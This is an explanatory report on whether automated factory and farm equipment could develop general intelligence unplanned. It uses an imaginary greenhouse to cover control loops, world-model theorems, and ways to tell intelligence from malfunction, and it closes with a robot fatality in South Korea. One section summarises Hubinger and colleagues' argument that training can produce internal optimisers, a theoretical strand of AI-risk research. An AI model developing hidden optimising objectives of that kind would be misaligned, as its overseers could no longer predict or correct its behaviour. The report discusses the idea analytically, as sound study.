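# Could factory and farm automation become intelligent without anyone planning it?

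## What runs an automated factory or farm, and what is being asked

Industrial automation is the use of machines and control programs to run physical processes, such as welding car bodies, refining oil or heating a greenhouse, with little moment-to-moment attention from people. Almost all of the equipment is narrow, meaning that engineers build and test each machine or program for one task or a small fixed set of tasks. Some AI laboratories are trying to build general systems. The question here is whether general ability could also arise as a by-product in the narrow equipment already used in factories and on farms, without anyone intending or foreseeing it.

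Much depends on what is inside the equipment, especially which parts can change once it is running. An imaginary tomato greenhouse, for example, might have four automated systems. A heating loop holds the air at a chosen temperature, and a camera grades the harvested fruit. A climate optimiser chooses the temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide level for each part of the day, and learns from how the crop responds. A robot arm picks the tomatoes. It is controlled by a robot foundation model, a large model that its developers trained on varied images, text and robot data and then adapted to this machine and this job.

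### From the thermometer to the robot

The basic unit of automation is the control loop. The US standards agency NIST describes it in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) as a sensor, a controller and an actuator working on some process. The sensor measures a physical property. The controller compares the measurement with a target value, called the set point, and works out a command for the actuator to carry out. In the greenhouse, these are a thermometer, a small computer in a cabinet and a motorised valve on a hot-water pipe.

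The small computer is usually a programmable logic controller, or PLC, an industrial computer that reads sensors, runs a fixed program and sets outputs in a repeating cycle. The device goes back to 1968, when General Motors wanted a replacement for hard-wired relays, which electricians had to rewire whenever the process changed. Each pass through the PLC's cycle, called a scan, typically finishes within tens of milliseconds. A line of the greenhouse program might close the roof vents whenever the wind gauge reads above 15 metres per second, and it will still do the same thing after a year and roughly a billion scans.

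Heating needs something smoother than an on–off rule, and here engineers mostly use proportional–integral–derivative (PID) control. With *e* for the error, meaning the set point minus the measurement, *Regulation Theory* (2016) gives the formula as:

u(t) = Kp · e(t) + Ki · ∫ e(t) dt + Kd · de(t)/dt

The output *u* is the command to the valve. The gains Kp, Ki and Kd are constants that an engineer chooses. The proportional term responds to the present error, the integral term to the error accumulated so far, and the derivative term to how fast the error is changing.

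Suppose the set point is 20 °C, the air is at 18 °C and warming by 0.1 °C a minute, and the errors over about the past 15 minutes add up to 30 degree-minutes. With gains of 10, 0.5 and 20 (in percent of valve opening, with time in minutes), the controller computes 10 × 2 + 0.5 × 30 + 20 × (−0.1) = 20 + 15 − 2, and opens the valve to 33%. A minute later, the error has fallen to 1.9 °C and the running sum has grown to about 32, so the result is 19 + 16 − 2, again 33%. Once the air settles at 20 °C, the proportional and derivative terms are zero, and the running sum alone keeps the valve open to replace the heat lost through the glass.

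So the loop carries over only a single number from its past, and its formula contains nothing about tomatoes, boilers or winter. Refinements can change the three gains, but the formula stays the same. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) describes a common one, a lookup table that swaps in different gains for different operating conditions. The commercial autotuner EXACT, which *Model-Free PID Tuning by Step-Response Inspection* (2026) treats as its closest precedent, goes a little further. It detects how far the response overshoots and how quickly the swings die away, then adjusts the gains by heuristic rules.

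Supervisory software sits above the loops. In a distributed control system, the usual arrangement for a refinery or a car plant, a supervisory controller sends set points to the field controllers and collects data from them, while operators watch and intervene through screens. NIST notes that loops can be nested, with the result of one becoming the set point of another. The greenhouse's climate optimiser controls the valve only through the heating loop, for example by lowering tonight's set point from 20 °C to 18 °C.

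The standard industrial optimiser is model predictive control. The program uses a mathematical model of the process to predict the results of various sequences of moves, applies the first move of the best sequence, and then recalculates with fresh measurements. *The Future Internet of Things and Security of its Control Systems* (2016) describes it as typically supervising a base layer of PID controllers. Engineers usually fit the model beforehand, whereas the greenhouse optimiser keeps revising its own.

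Robots are supervised within this same hierarchy. In NIST's example of a manufacturing cell, a cell-level supervisor oversees a machine controller, which processes the part, and a robot controller, which handles raw stock and finished goods. A conventional arm repeats motions that an engineer has programmed. Plants with dangerous processes also have a safety system with its own sensors, logic and actuators, which brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. This system is often independent of the control systems described above, although some modern designs let the two communicate. The greenhouse equivalent would be a cut-out that shuts off the boiler at a fixed temperature, regardless of the optimiser's set point.

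### What can change in each kind of system

A person wrote the heating loop's rules. The other three systems in the greenhouse contain models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on numbers (parameters) learned from data during training. Training is the phase in which the parameters change, and deployment is the phase in which the system does its job. Learned systems differ mainly in whether these two phases overlap.

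| Class | In the greenhouse | What can change while it works |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | Heating loop | Measurements and running totals; the rules stay as the engineer wrote them |
| Frozen model | Grading camera | The images coming in; the parameters stay as training left them |
| Online learner | Climate optimiser | The parameters themselves, from the data that the operation produces |
| General model given a narrow job | Picking robot | Usually not the parameters, but the job: a new instruction can draw different behaviour from the same model |

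The optimiser might be trained by reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Here the reward could be the value of the harvest minus the cost of energy. The grower sets the reward, and training then determines the optimiser's parameters without anyone choosing them.

The boundaries between these classes are not sharp. A self-tuning PID loop is an online learner in a very limited sense, and a frozen model can change from one season to the next if its supplier retrains it. EE World, a trade publication, reports a talk in which Deepu Talla, who runs robotics at the chip company NVIDIA, described deployment as the start of a cycle in which robots in the field produce data, the data go back into training, and a new version goes out. In NVIDIA's scheme, one computer trains the model, a second tests it in simulation, and a third runs it on the robot.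 A model updated this way never learns while it is working, but it could change a great deal over five years. Unlike changes in an online learner, each change arrives as a new version that someone has had the chance to test first.

A change in a plant's behaviour is also weak evidence that its controller has changed. According to *The Future Internet of Things and Security of its Control Systems*, half of the PID loops in a typical plant perform worse after six months. The formula in those loops stays the same, but it produces different results as valves stick, sensors drift and pipes foul. Anyone who reports that a plant has begun to act strangely needs to rule out these faults before considering more unusual explanations.

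### How common each kind is

Fixed programs dominate by a very wide margin. In 2026, *Model-Free PID Tuning by Step-Response Inspection* still described PID as the dominant industrial controller, though its supporting figure, 97% of regulatory loops, comes from a 2002 survey of some eleven thousand controllers. Åström and Hägglund (2019), control engineers at Lund University, make an educated guess that billions of PID loops are installed each year. Engineers have predicted since at least 1982 that self-adapting controllers would make PID obsolete. Some factory floors have run the same PLCs for 20 to 30 years, according to the EE World report.

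Industrial robots are counted well, but there is little good data on what runs them. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, reported a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in its September 2026 release, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and China accounted for 59%. The IFR expects 806,000 installations in 2029. These totals don't separate arms that replay a fixed path from arms that a learned model steers, so they show little more than how many robots there are in which something unplanned might happen.

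Farms are a much smaller market. IFR's *Weltweiter Boom bei Service-Robotern* reports that suppliers sold almost 19,500 agricultural robots in 2024, 6% fewer than in 2023, mainly because of weaker sales of robots for cultivation and milking. The true number is probably higher, because the federation's figures for these robots come from a sample of suppliers, which it does not scale up to the whole industry.

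The newest arrivals are general models given narrow jobs. According to EE World's account of Talla's talk, the robotics industry still runs on specialist models, each good at one thing and brittle outside it, and has no equivalent of ChatGPT yet. Talla's company sells the computers on which people would train such a model, so he has a strong incentive to say that more computing can close the gap. His admission that the gap exists is probably more reliable. Robots with general-purpose bodies are not yet general workers either. About 7,000 full-size humanoid robots were sold in 2025, and IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* adds that most current applications are specialised and often need a human to operate the robot remotely.

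General models may also be entering factories less conspicuously. The same talk included five projects at the manufacturing campus of Advantech, a maker of industrial computers, where vision-language models (trained on images and text together) were reducing false alarms in quality inspection. The report gives no figures. Such a model does the same job as the greenhouse's grading camera but has learned far more than the job requires, and a plant manager looking at the inspection station might not see the difference.

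Nobody appears to publish a count of online learners in service. The evidence above suggests that they are much rarer than PID loops, but it doesn't support a stronger claim.

### General, unplanned, emergent

General ability means competence at many unlike tasks, including tasks for which nobody trained or configured the system. PID control is widely used, but no one would call it general. Åström and Hägglund find it in phones, cars, air conditioning and atomic force microscopes, and in each place it does the same job, with an engineer having set it up to control one quantity. A picking robot that moves from tomatoes to peppers has shown some breadth, but to count as general it would have to handle jobs as different from picking as diagnosing a pump or planning a delivery.

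An ability is unplanned if none of the people who built, trained or installed the system intended or foresaw it. If the developer of the picking robot wanted it to handle all sorts of objects, that ability was planned, even if the grower had no idea.

Emergence is the appearance of a property that nobody specified. The word has two easily confused senses, since the property can belong to one trained model or to a group of interacting parts. NIST uses "emergent behavior" once, without defining it, for what follows when office computing technology enters physical systems. It probably means the group sense, because the context is how safety, security and privacy come to depend on one another. Neither sense implies intelligence. If the greenhouse's heaters and vents start working against each other, warming and cooling the air by turns all night, that is emergent behaviour in a group, but all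 it does is waste gas.

Intelligence here means competence that an observer can test by setting tasks, while consciousness means having experiences. Evidence that a greenhouse had become intelligent would not show whether it experienced anything.

### Three different claims

People who worry that automation might "become intelligent" could mean any of three very different things, as the greenhouse shows.

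A system might gain the ability after installation. Suppose the climate optimiser can only choose set points when it arrives. Three winters later, after continual updates to its parameters, it can also plan the picking rota, diagnose a failing pump and judge when to buy gas. To establish this, the grower would need a copy of the optimiser saved on the day of delivery. If the old copy fails at these unfamiliar tasks and the new one succeeds, the optimiser developed the ability in between. The heating loop could not develop such skills, because its three gains and running sum have no room to store them, and the grading camera could not while its parameters stay frozen. Even the optimiser would be awkward to test. Its only outputs are set points, so a tester looking for an ability to plan rotas would have to connect new outputs or look inside the model.

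The ability might also have been there from the start, unnoticed. The grower has tested the picking robot only on tomatoes. One evening a worker types in an instruction to stack the empty crates, and the robot stacks them. A copy from the day of delivery would have done the same, so the robot has not gained the ability since then. It had a latent ability, one that a model already has but does not show in the job its owner gave it. Freezing the parameters would not have prevented this, because they were frozen all along. A wider set of tests before installation would have revealed the ability. Whether it was unplanned depends on what the developer knew.

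The remaining possibility is that the ability belongs to the group. The camera reports how much ripe fruit is coming in, the optimiser cools the air to slow ripening when the robot falls behind, and the robot's pace affects what the camera records. Together they might match the harvest to the picking capacity, which nobody programmed and no single part can do. Testing the parts one at a time would miss this, because it happens only when they are connected. The group would then have an emergent ability but remain narrow, because matching a harvest to picking capacity is still one task. For the larger claim to be true, the group would need competence at many unlike tasks that none of its members has.

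Real cases may not fit neatly into one category. Over a winter, the optimiser might learn that sending the robot certain instructions raises the optimiser's reward, and so bring out an ability the robot had had since delivery. This would involve learning after installation, a latent ability and an interaction between two systems. Without saved copies of both systems, a grower would find it very hard to tell which of the three was responsible.

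## Theory: when a controller has reason to become general

A popular explanation of how automation might become intelligent is that connecting enough devices creates so much complexity that intelligence eventually appears. *Is AI Dangerous?*, a post on Scientific American's former blog network, gives a cautious version of this explanation. It cites an estimate of about 15 billion active internet connections, to everything from toilets to factories, and raises the possibility that something like a strong AI could emerge from them, but acknowledges that nobody knows. It also addresses the objection that a box of spare parts does not turn into a bicycle, arguing that the internet is different because so many of its algorithms are designed to find structure in data.

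But the argument from complexity leaves out a process that selects for general ability. Each of those algorithms finds structure for a particular purpose, such as routing packets or predicting purchases, and its developers keep whichever version does that job best, regardless of what else it could do. A refinery with 5,000 control loops is more complex than one with 50, but it still gains nothing from being able to plan a delivery. Brains are complex too, but evolution also spent hundreds of millions of years favouring animals that could cope with varied problems.

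So the useful question is which kinds of job a general controller would do better than a narrow one. Mathematical results about this are called selection theorems. According to *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, they usually show that agents selected under a certain criterion have a certain property. The property researchers have studied most here is having a world model, an internal representation that lets a system predict the results of its actions.

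### Does a good controller need a model?

The classic result is the good regulator theorem. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that a good regulator must model what it controls. In their set-up, a system is in some state S, a regulator takes an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. The less the outcome varies, as measured by its entropy, the better the regulator. An outcome with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit, one with a 90–10 split has about 0.47 bits, and one that never varies has 0 bits.

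They proved that the simplest regulator that minimises the entropy of outcomes chooses its action as a function of the system's state. Suppose that, in one state, a regulator sometimes takes an action leading to one outcome and sometimes an action leading to another. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would lower the entropy, so this regulator is not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore randomise only between actions that have the same outcome, and it can settle on one action per state without changing the entropy.

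In the theorem, "model" means only this function from states to actions. An on–off thermostat has one, since it maps cold air to "on" and warm air to "off". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that even a regulator that takes the same action in every state can qualify. The theorem also defines success as low entropy in the outcomes, which is odd because a heater that reliably cooks the tomatoes at 60 °C would count as perfect. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that an unnecessarily complex regulator can be optimal without being a model. They also considered thermostat-style control primitive, because it responds only after the temperature has drifted. Their 1970 paper has more than 1,700 citations, and according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, people still dispute whether it proves what its title claims.

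Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, worked out when a regulator really would need a model inside it. His regulator receives information in two rounds and has to store a summary of the first round until the second arrives. He proved that the summary must amount to a full probability distribution over the system's possible states, given four conditions:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
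- It has to carry information forward from the first round to the second.
- Storage is costly, so it keeps as little as it can.
- The second round can pose many different problems, enough that any difference in the distribution would matter to at least one of them.

The last condition matters most for automation. A heating loop's task is always the same: to reach the set point. The greenhouse's climate optimiser might come closer if it stores what it learned overnight and then receives news in the morning that gas is expensive, a heatwave is coming or a supermarket wants its fruit early. Even then, the proof applies only to optimal controllers, and no real controller is optimal. Wentworth was unsure whether his treatment of imperfect information would carry over to regulators that minimise entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* has since proved a version for that case.

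In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) start with a "good set" of conditions, such as a room between 19 and 25 °C, and look for combinations of controller state and environment state from which the pair never leaves the good set. An observer can then read each controller state as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that go with it. They prove that these beliefs always update consistently as sensor readings come in, so every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model. This includes a doorstop, which has only one state, so its "belief" never changes. The heating loop is much closer to a doorstop than to a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. It keeps one running sum, which an observer could read as a belief about how much heat the greenhouse is losing.

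That running sum is a simple case of the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in 1976. To cancel a persistent disturbance completely, and keep doing so when the plant's properties shift slightly, a controller must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. For a constant heat loss, an integral term is enough. To cancel a smooth day-and-night swing in outdoor temperature, the controller would need an internal oscillator with a 24-hour period. This is a real model, and its complexity depends on what the controller has to cancel. The principle does not require a heating loop to represent boilers, markets or people.

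### Many goals, and more than one step

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced "good at regulating" with "good at many goals". Their agent takes a goal as an input and chooses actions to achieve it. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot has to either fix a faulty machine through a sequence of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The number of subgoals in a sequence is its depth, *n*. For every goal up to that depth, the agent must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent, so δ is a failure rate relative to the optimum.

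They also assume a simple environment. It has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities governing what follows each action never change. The agent must have at least two actions available and must not choose at random. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to some next state. Then an outsider can work out an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most:

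|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For an even chance (P = 0.5) and a failure rate of 10%, the bound is about 0.75 at depth 2, which is too loose to be useful. It falls to about 0.11 at depth 51 and 0.03 at depth 501. Depth can also make up for poor performance, since an agent that achieves goals of depth 501 only a tenth as often as the best possible agent still reveals the probability to within 0.1.

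The extraction method makes the agent choose between two goals. Suppose that opening the vents in humid air dries it by the next step with probability 0.7. A tester asks the agent to open the vents in humid air ten times and either dry the air at most *r* times or dry it more than *r* times. The agent must commit to one goal with its first action. As the tester raises *r* from 0 to 10, the "at most *r*" goal becomes more likely to succeed. An optimal agent switches to it at 7, because the chance of seven or fewer successes is 62%, while the chance of six or fewer is only 35%. From a switch at 7, the tester can infer that the probability lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole table of probabilities. An imperfect agent may switch at a slightly wrong point, which is why δ appears in the bound.

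Richens and colleagues tested this in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. Even so, the average error of the recovered model shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at roughly the rate in the bound.

The result does not apply to an agent whose goals must all be met in the next step. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. Opening the vents is the right choice whether the vents succeed 90% of the time and the heater 20%, or the vents 51% and the heater 50%. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about the underlying probabilities. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, likewise notes that trivial or constant policies can be enough for immediate control.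 A short-sighted controller therefore doesn't need a world model to do its job, though it may still have one.

Later work has removed several of the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended it to agents that act partly at random and cannot see everything. Instead of good performance on every goal, Nayebi required only good average performance, which is much easier to imagine in a real machine. But Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent whose actions depend only on its goal and the current state cannot keep its failure rate below any fixed limit as goals get deeper. They therefore certify the agent's world model one transition at a time. For example, an agent may know what happens when it opens the vents but be wrong about the boiler if none of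 its successes depend on the boiler.

Richens and colleagues need only a small set of simple goals for their proof, and they infer that learning a few tasks could in principle give an agent enough knowledge for tasks it never trained on. This is probably the best theoretical support for unplanned general ability. But an ordinary industrial controller doesn't accept arbitrary goals. The heating loop accepts one number, and the climate optimiser has one built-in reward. The theorem also concerns only a model of the agent's own environment, which for the optimiser is a greenhouse. To master every possible goal there, the optimiser would need an excellent model of greenhouses, but that model wouldn't cover delivery routes.

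Having a world model isn't enough for general ability. Model predictive control plans with an explicit model, yet it remains narrow. Richens and colleagues similarly note that their theorem proves the agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, but does not establish whether the agent uses it to plan.

Equipment faults may be a more realistic source of pressure on a controller to become general. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent which performs well across a family of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, a result that *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) summarises. A controller that coped with every kind of breakdown would therefore have learned a lot about cause and effect in its plant. In practice, technicians usually fix breakdowns, so the controller may have little need to learn this.

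### What would count as general?

Two well-known formal definitions of intelligence help to show how far the heating loop is from general ability. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed "universal intelligence" in 2007. For an agent π it is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and K is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment. The factor 2^(−K) gives simple environments the most weight, and each extra bit of program length halves the weight. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because K is not computable. The weights also depend on the choice of programming language.

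The heating loop would do well in environments that reward holding one quantity near a target with one actuator. Some of these environments are simple, so they get significant weight. In all other environments, the loop would keep computing valve positions regardless of the reward and do about as well as any other arbitrary fixed rule.

François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. Without its weights and averages, his formula divides generalisation difficulty by the sum of prior knowledge and experience. The heating loop scores zero on this measure, because an engineer supplied its gains and it acquires no new skills however long it runs. An autotuner that adjusts its own gains would score slightly above zero on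 a very small range of tasks. If the picking robot's frozen model can already do many jobs but cannot pick up new ones, the robot could do well by Legg and Hutter's definition and badly by Chollet's.

Philosophers disagree along similar lines about whether a large collection of narrow skills could count as general. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell reserve the word "intelligence" for reusing a few compact ideas across many problems. In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) replies that human experts mostly don't work like this. In one experiment he cites, only 3 of 15 participants solved a medical puzzle after reading a story that contained the solution, when nobody told them the story was relevant. Surgeons' skill at one procedure often fails to transfer to closely related ones. Kilov argues that if such brittle expertise counts as intelligence in people, then a system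 made of millions of specialised modules could count as general too.

Kilov's argument makes it easier for a group of controllers to count as general, but his "archipelago of experts" would still need experts in thousands of different kinds of task. A refinery wouldn't qualify, because its thousands of control loops all do the same kind.

### When training might produce an optimiser

Evan Hubinger and colleagues considered a more specific route in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training is an optimiser because it searches for parameters that score well. They asked when training would produce a model that is also an optimiser, meaning one that searches through possible actions or plans for those that do well on an objective represented inside the model. They call such a model a mesa-optimiser.

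Their main argument is about variety. Suppose that training has a total of P units of optimisation to spend on N kinds of situation (P no longer stands for a probability here). If it prepares a response to each kind separately, each gets P/N units. Alternatively, it could spend *x* units on building an internal search procedure, which then contributes f(x) units of its own whenever the model runs. Each situation then gets:

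(P − x)/N + f(x)

When P = 1,000, x = 200 and f(x) = 20, prepared responses do better with 5 kinds of situation, giving 200 units for each kind against the internal optimiser's 160 + 20 = 180. With 50 kinds, the optimiser does better, giving 36 units against 20. Greater variety favours internal search because prepared responses have to share a fixed budget.

Hubinger and colleagues also expected that the model would need enough capacity to hold a search procedure, and that training would have to be able to find one by small improvements. A preference for simple models would help, since a search procedure can be much shorter than a long list of responses. Memory that carries over from one step to the next would also help. The climate optimiser's situation is not very favourable because, although it faces many combinations of weather, crop stage and energy price, a single smooth rule might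 handle nearly all of them.

The argument has weaknesses. Nobody knows how to measure a unit of optimisation in a neural network, so the formula can't be used to work out how many kinds of situation are enough. A network might also handle great variety by accumulating heuristics, without ever searching, much as Kilov thinks human experts do. Experimenters have found signs of internal planning in some trained agents, which makes the idea more credible. But the hypothesis is about how a system works inside, not how many things it can do, and an agent that plans within one task is still narrow. A mesa-optimiser in the greenhouse might only search for good set points.

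### Room for the ability, and data to learn it from

Some controllers, such as the heating loop, store too little information to have general ability. The loop's three gains and running sum, at 32 bits each, total 128 bits, the same as 16 characters of plain text.

A small neural controller has more capacity. One with ten sensor readings as inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and three outputs has (10 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 3 + 3) = 5,059 parameters, or about 20 kilobytes at 32 bits each. That is plenty for a complicated heating rule but seems far too little for competence at many different tasks, although nobody has proved a minimum.

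A robot foundation model with 3 billion parameters has a billion parameters for each of the loop's three gains. At 16 bits each, the parameters take up 6 gigabytes. Capacity is no longer an obvious obstacle, so the question is what the parameters come to encode.

A repetitive process supplies little new information. Suppose the climate optimiser reads ten sensors once a minute, at 12 bits per reading. That makes about 5.3 million readings a year, or 7.9 megabytes of raw data, but most of it is predictable. If each reading matches the optimiser's prediction 99% of the time, and otherwise lands one step above or below it with equal probability, it carries only about 0.09 bits of new information on average. The year's total is then about 60 kilobytes. At that rate, the greenhouse would take 100,000 years to supply 6 gigabytes of new information, and much of it would be sensor noise.

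Good control removes the variation that a learner would learn from. A greenhouse that stays at 20 °C provides no evidence about what happens at 35 °C. Engineers who build models of a process from data therefore often disturb it on purpose, and they call data with enough variation "persistently exciting". A plant manager has good reasons to avoid such disturbances.

Cameras do supply far more information than thermometers, but a grading camera's images are nearly all of tomatoes. The amount of incoming data also doesn't strictly limit ability, because a system can gain skill through computation. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet programs have become superhuman at the game by playing against themselves. But those programs practised on millions of varied games, were rewarded for winning, and learned only chess. The greenhouse provides neither that variety nor any reward for unrelated skills.

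Training on the developer's varied data fills a foundation model's capacity before the model is deployed. The picking robot is therefore much more likely to have latent abilities from that training than to acquire general ability on the job. Further training on one narrow job may even make a network forget some of what it could already do.

### The conditions, and how firmly each is established

The conditions below look necessary for a single system to gain general ability after installation. If the ability was already latent at installation, the conditions apply to the developer's training instead.

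| Condition | Proved or conjectured |
|---|---|
| Operation can change something that lasts, either parameters or memory | Proved, by simple logic: a system with nothing to change will always respond to the same input in the same way |
| There is enough storage for the ability | Proved that storage limits how many different behaviours a system can hold; the amount that general ability needs is unknown |
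| The system has a world model | Proved for agents that are reliably good at multi-step goals in idealised environments; conjectured for real plants |
| Something selects for success at many unlike tasks, including tasks with several steps | Conjectured; the theorems start from an agent that is already competent and don't establish what kind of training produces one |
| The data vary enough to learn from | Proved in a limited sense: data cannot distinguish two models that differ only in conditions that never occur. That repetitive work rules out general ability is conjectured |
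| The system searches internally for good actions | Conjectured, and possibly not necessary, since a large enough collection of heuristics might do instead |

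## Reported cases, and how to tell intelligence from malfunction

Reports that a machine has become intelligent usually start from one surprising event, such as a robot making sudden, violent movements or two programs exchanging messages that nobody can read. The event shows that someone's expectations were wrong, but not whether the machine gained an ability, already had it or broke down.

### The four checks

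Four questions help tell these possibilities apart. The list was written for this report and isn't an established protocol, but it draws on methods engineers and researchers already use.

- What changed?
- Does the skill transfer?
- What inside the system produces the behaviour?
- What ordinary cause would explain it?

To find out what changed, an investigator compares the system with the version its owner accepted at installation. This is easy for fixed programs and frozen models, because a checksum (a short code computed from a file) will almost certainly change if even one bit of the file does. A system that learns while it runs changes its parameters all the time, so the investigator has to give the old and new copies the same recorded sensor readings and compare their outputs. The comparison also has to cover stored memory, supporting software and connections to other machines, since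 an ability may depend on several machines working together.

Testing for transfer requires held-out tasks, which played no part in the system's training or configuration. The tester picks the tasks and the pass marks in advance, runs each task many times, and gives the same tasks to a copy of the system saved on the day of delivery. People who know the right answers should stay away from the controls. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Clever Hans, a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, was responding to tiny movements by the questioner. Hans couldn't give the right answer when the questioner didn't know it.

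Researchers usually look inside a neural network by probing and intervention. Suppose the grower suspects that the climate optimiser has started to predict how many pickers will turn up tomorrow. A researcher would record the network's internal activity on many days and train a simple program, called a probe, to read the next day's number of pickers from it. A probe that succeeds shows only that the information is present. The researcher then alters the activity so that the probe reads "few pickers" when many are due. If the optimiser's set points change as they would when few are due, it was probably using the information. Running the same probe on an untrained network helps to check that the probe didn't do the learning itself.

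The ordinary explanations for apparent intelligence are bugs, sensor faults, hidden operators, badly specified goals and misreporting. It makes sense to test for these first because the tests take the least effort. Engineers can look for a bug by replaying the logged inputs through the program, and for a sensor fault by placing a second instrument beside the sensor. Cutting the remote connection exposes a hidden operator, which matters for humanoid robots because people often control them remotely. If the goal was badly specified, the strange behaviour will score well on the reward as written. To check for misreporting, a reporter can trace the story back to someone who was there.

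### Two formal tests of whether a system is pursuing something

People often describe a surprising machine as "trying" to do something. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives this a precise meaning by defining agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops water well, but it isn't an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

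Their small example is a mouse on the middle square of three. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so with probability 0.25 the mouse slips the opposite way from the one it chooses. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips with probability 0.75, these two probabilities swap. A mouse that moves to get cheese will switch to choosing left once it has had enough trials to learn about the ice, whereas a clockwork mouse that always turns right will keep doing so.

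By this definition, an ordinary thermostat isn't an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on whenever the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They treat most frozen models trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the training process adapts but the finished model generally doesn't.

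The greenhouse's heating loop therefore fails the test and the climate optimiser passes. If a wiring mistake made higher set points cool the greenhouse, the optimiser would eventually learn to send lower ones, so it is an agent, though a narrow one. The test is more useful for finding out what a system is pursuing. If the optimiser cools the crop before every holiday, a researcher could train a copy in a simulated greenhouse where cooling doesn't slow ripening. If the copy stops cooling before holidays, the original was probably cooling the crop to slow ripening. Doing this in the real greenhouse would be slow and might ruin a crop.

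MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a graded measure. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random. Their observer considers a whole family of imaginary agents, one for each possible level of success at the goal, with each agent otherwise behaving as randomly as it can. For a single decision, the score is:

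MEG = average of [ ln q(a) − ln(1/k) ]

Here *a* is the action the system takes, *k* is the number of actions available, and *q* is the probability that the best-predicting imaginary agent assigns to *a*. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.

Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-predicting agent also does so 80% of the time, so the average of ln q is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing between two directions gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse therefore scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because always avoiding it is equally unlikely to be an accident.

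The score can be read as an amount of evidence. A score of 0.19 means that each choice, on average, multiplies the odds in favour of a cheese-seeking mouse over a random one by about 1.2. Twenty independent choices would multiply them by more than 40. Easy goals provide less evidence. In an experiment on a small grid with a cliff along one edge, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in steps, and the score of the best possible behaviour fell each time because more policies would have done well. Similarly, a greenhouse that stays at 20 °C on a mild day provides little evidence about its controller.

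A high score doesn't imply much intelligence. A thermostat that always turns the heater on when it's cold and off when it's warm would get the maximum score for its one decision. The score also depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses. Any system without randomness scores the maximum if its "goal" is defined as taking the actions it takes, and a goal that nobody thought to measure can go unnoticed. A grower also can't compute the score from old logs alone, because the method requires running other policies in the same environment. Finally, random behaviour is a weak alternative explanation for industrial accidents, because broken equipment can behave consistently, as a valve does when it jams open.

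### Four cases from the news

In November 2023, an industrial robot at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, killed a man by gripping him and pressing him against a conveyor belt. He worked for a company that installs such robots and had come to check whether this one was working properly. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) relayed an agency report that the robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from the boxes of peppers it was handling. The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death* made the same claim in its headline.

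The police disagreed. In CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), the head of the local investigation said the machine had no advanced AI and "simply picks up boxes and puts them on pallets". A second officer said the robot had clearly not mistaken a person for a box. Security footage indicated that the man had approached holding a box, which probably triggered the robot. This account was preliminary, because the police were still investigating possible technical defects and human error. The Independent wrote that reported sensor problems had delayed the test by two days.

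The four checks point towards an accident on either account. No one reported a change to the robot's program, and it made the movement it was built to make. The box in the man's hands and the reported sensor problems are both ordinary causes. Even if the robot did mistake him for a box, the mistake would show a lack of ability.

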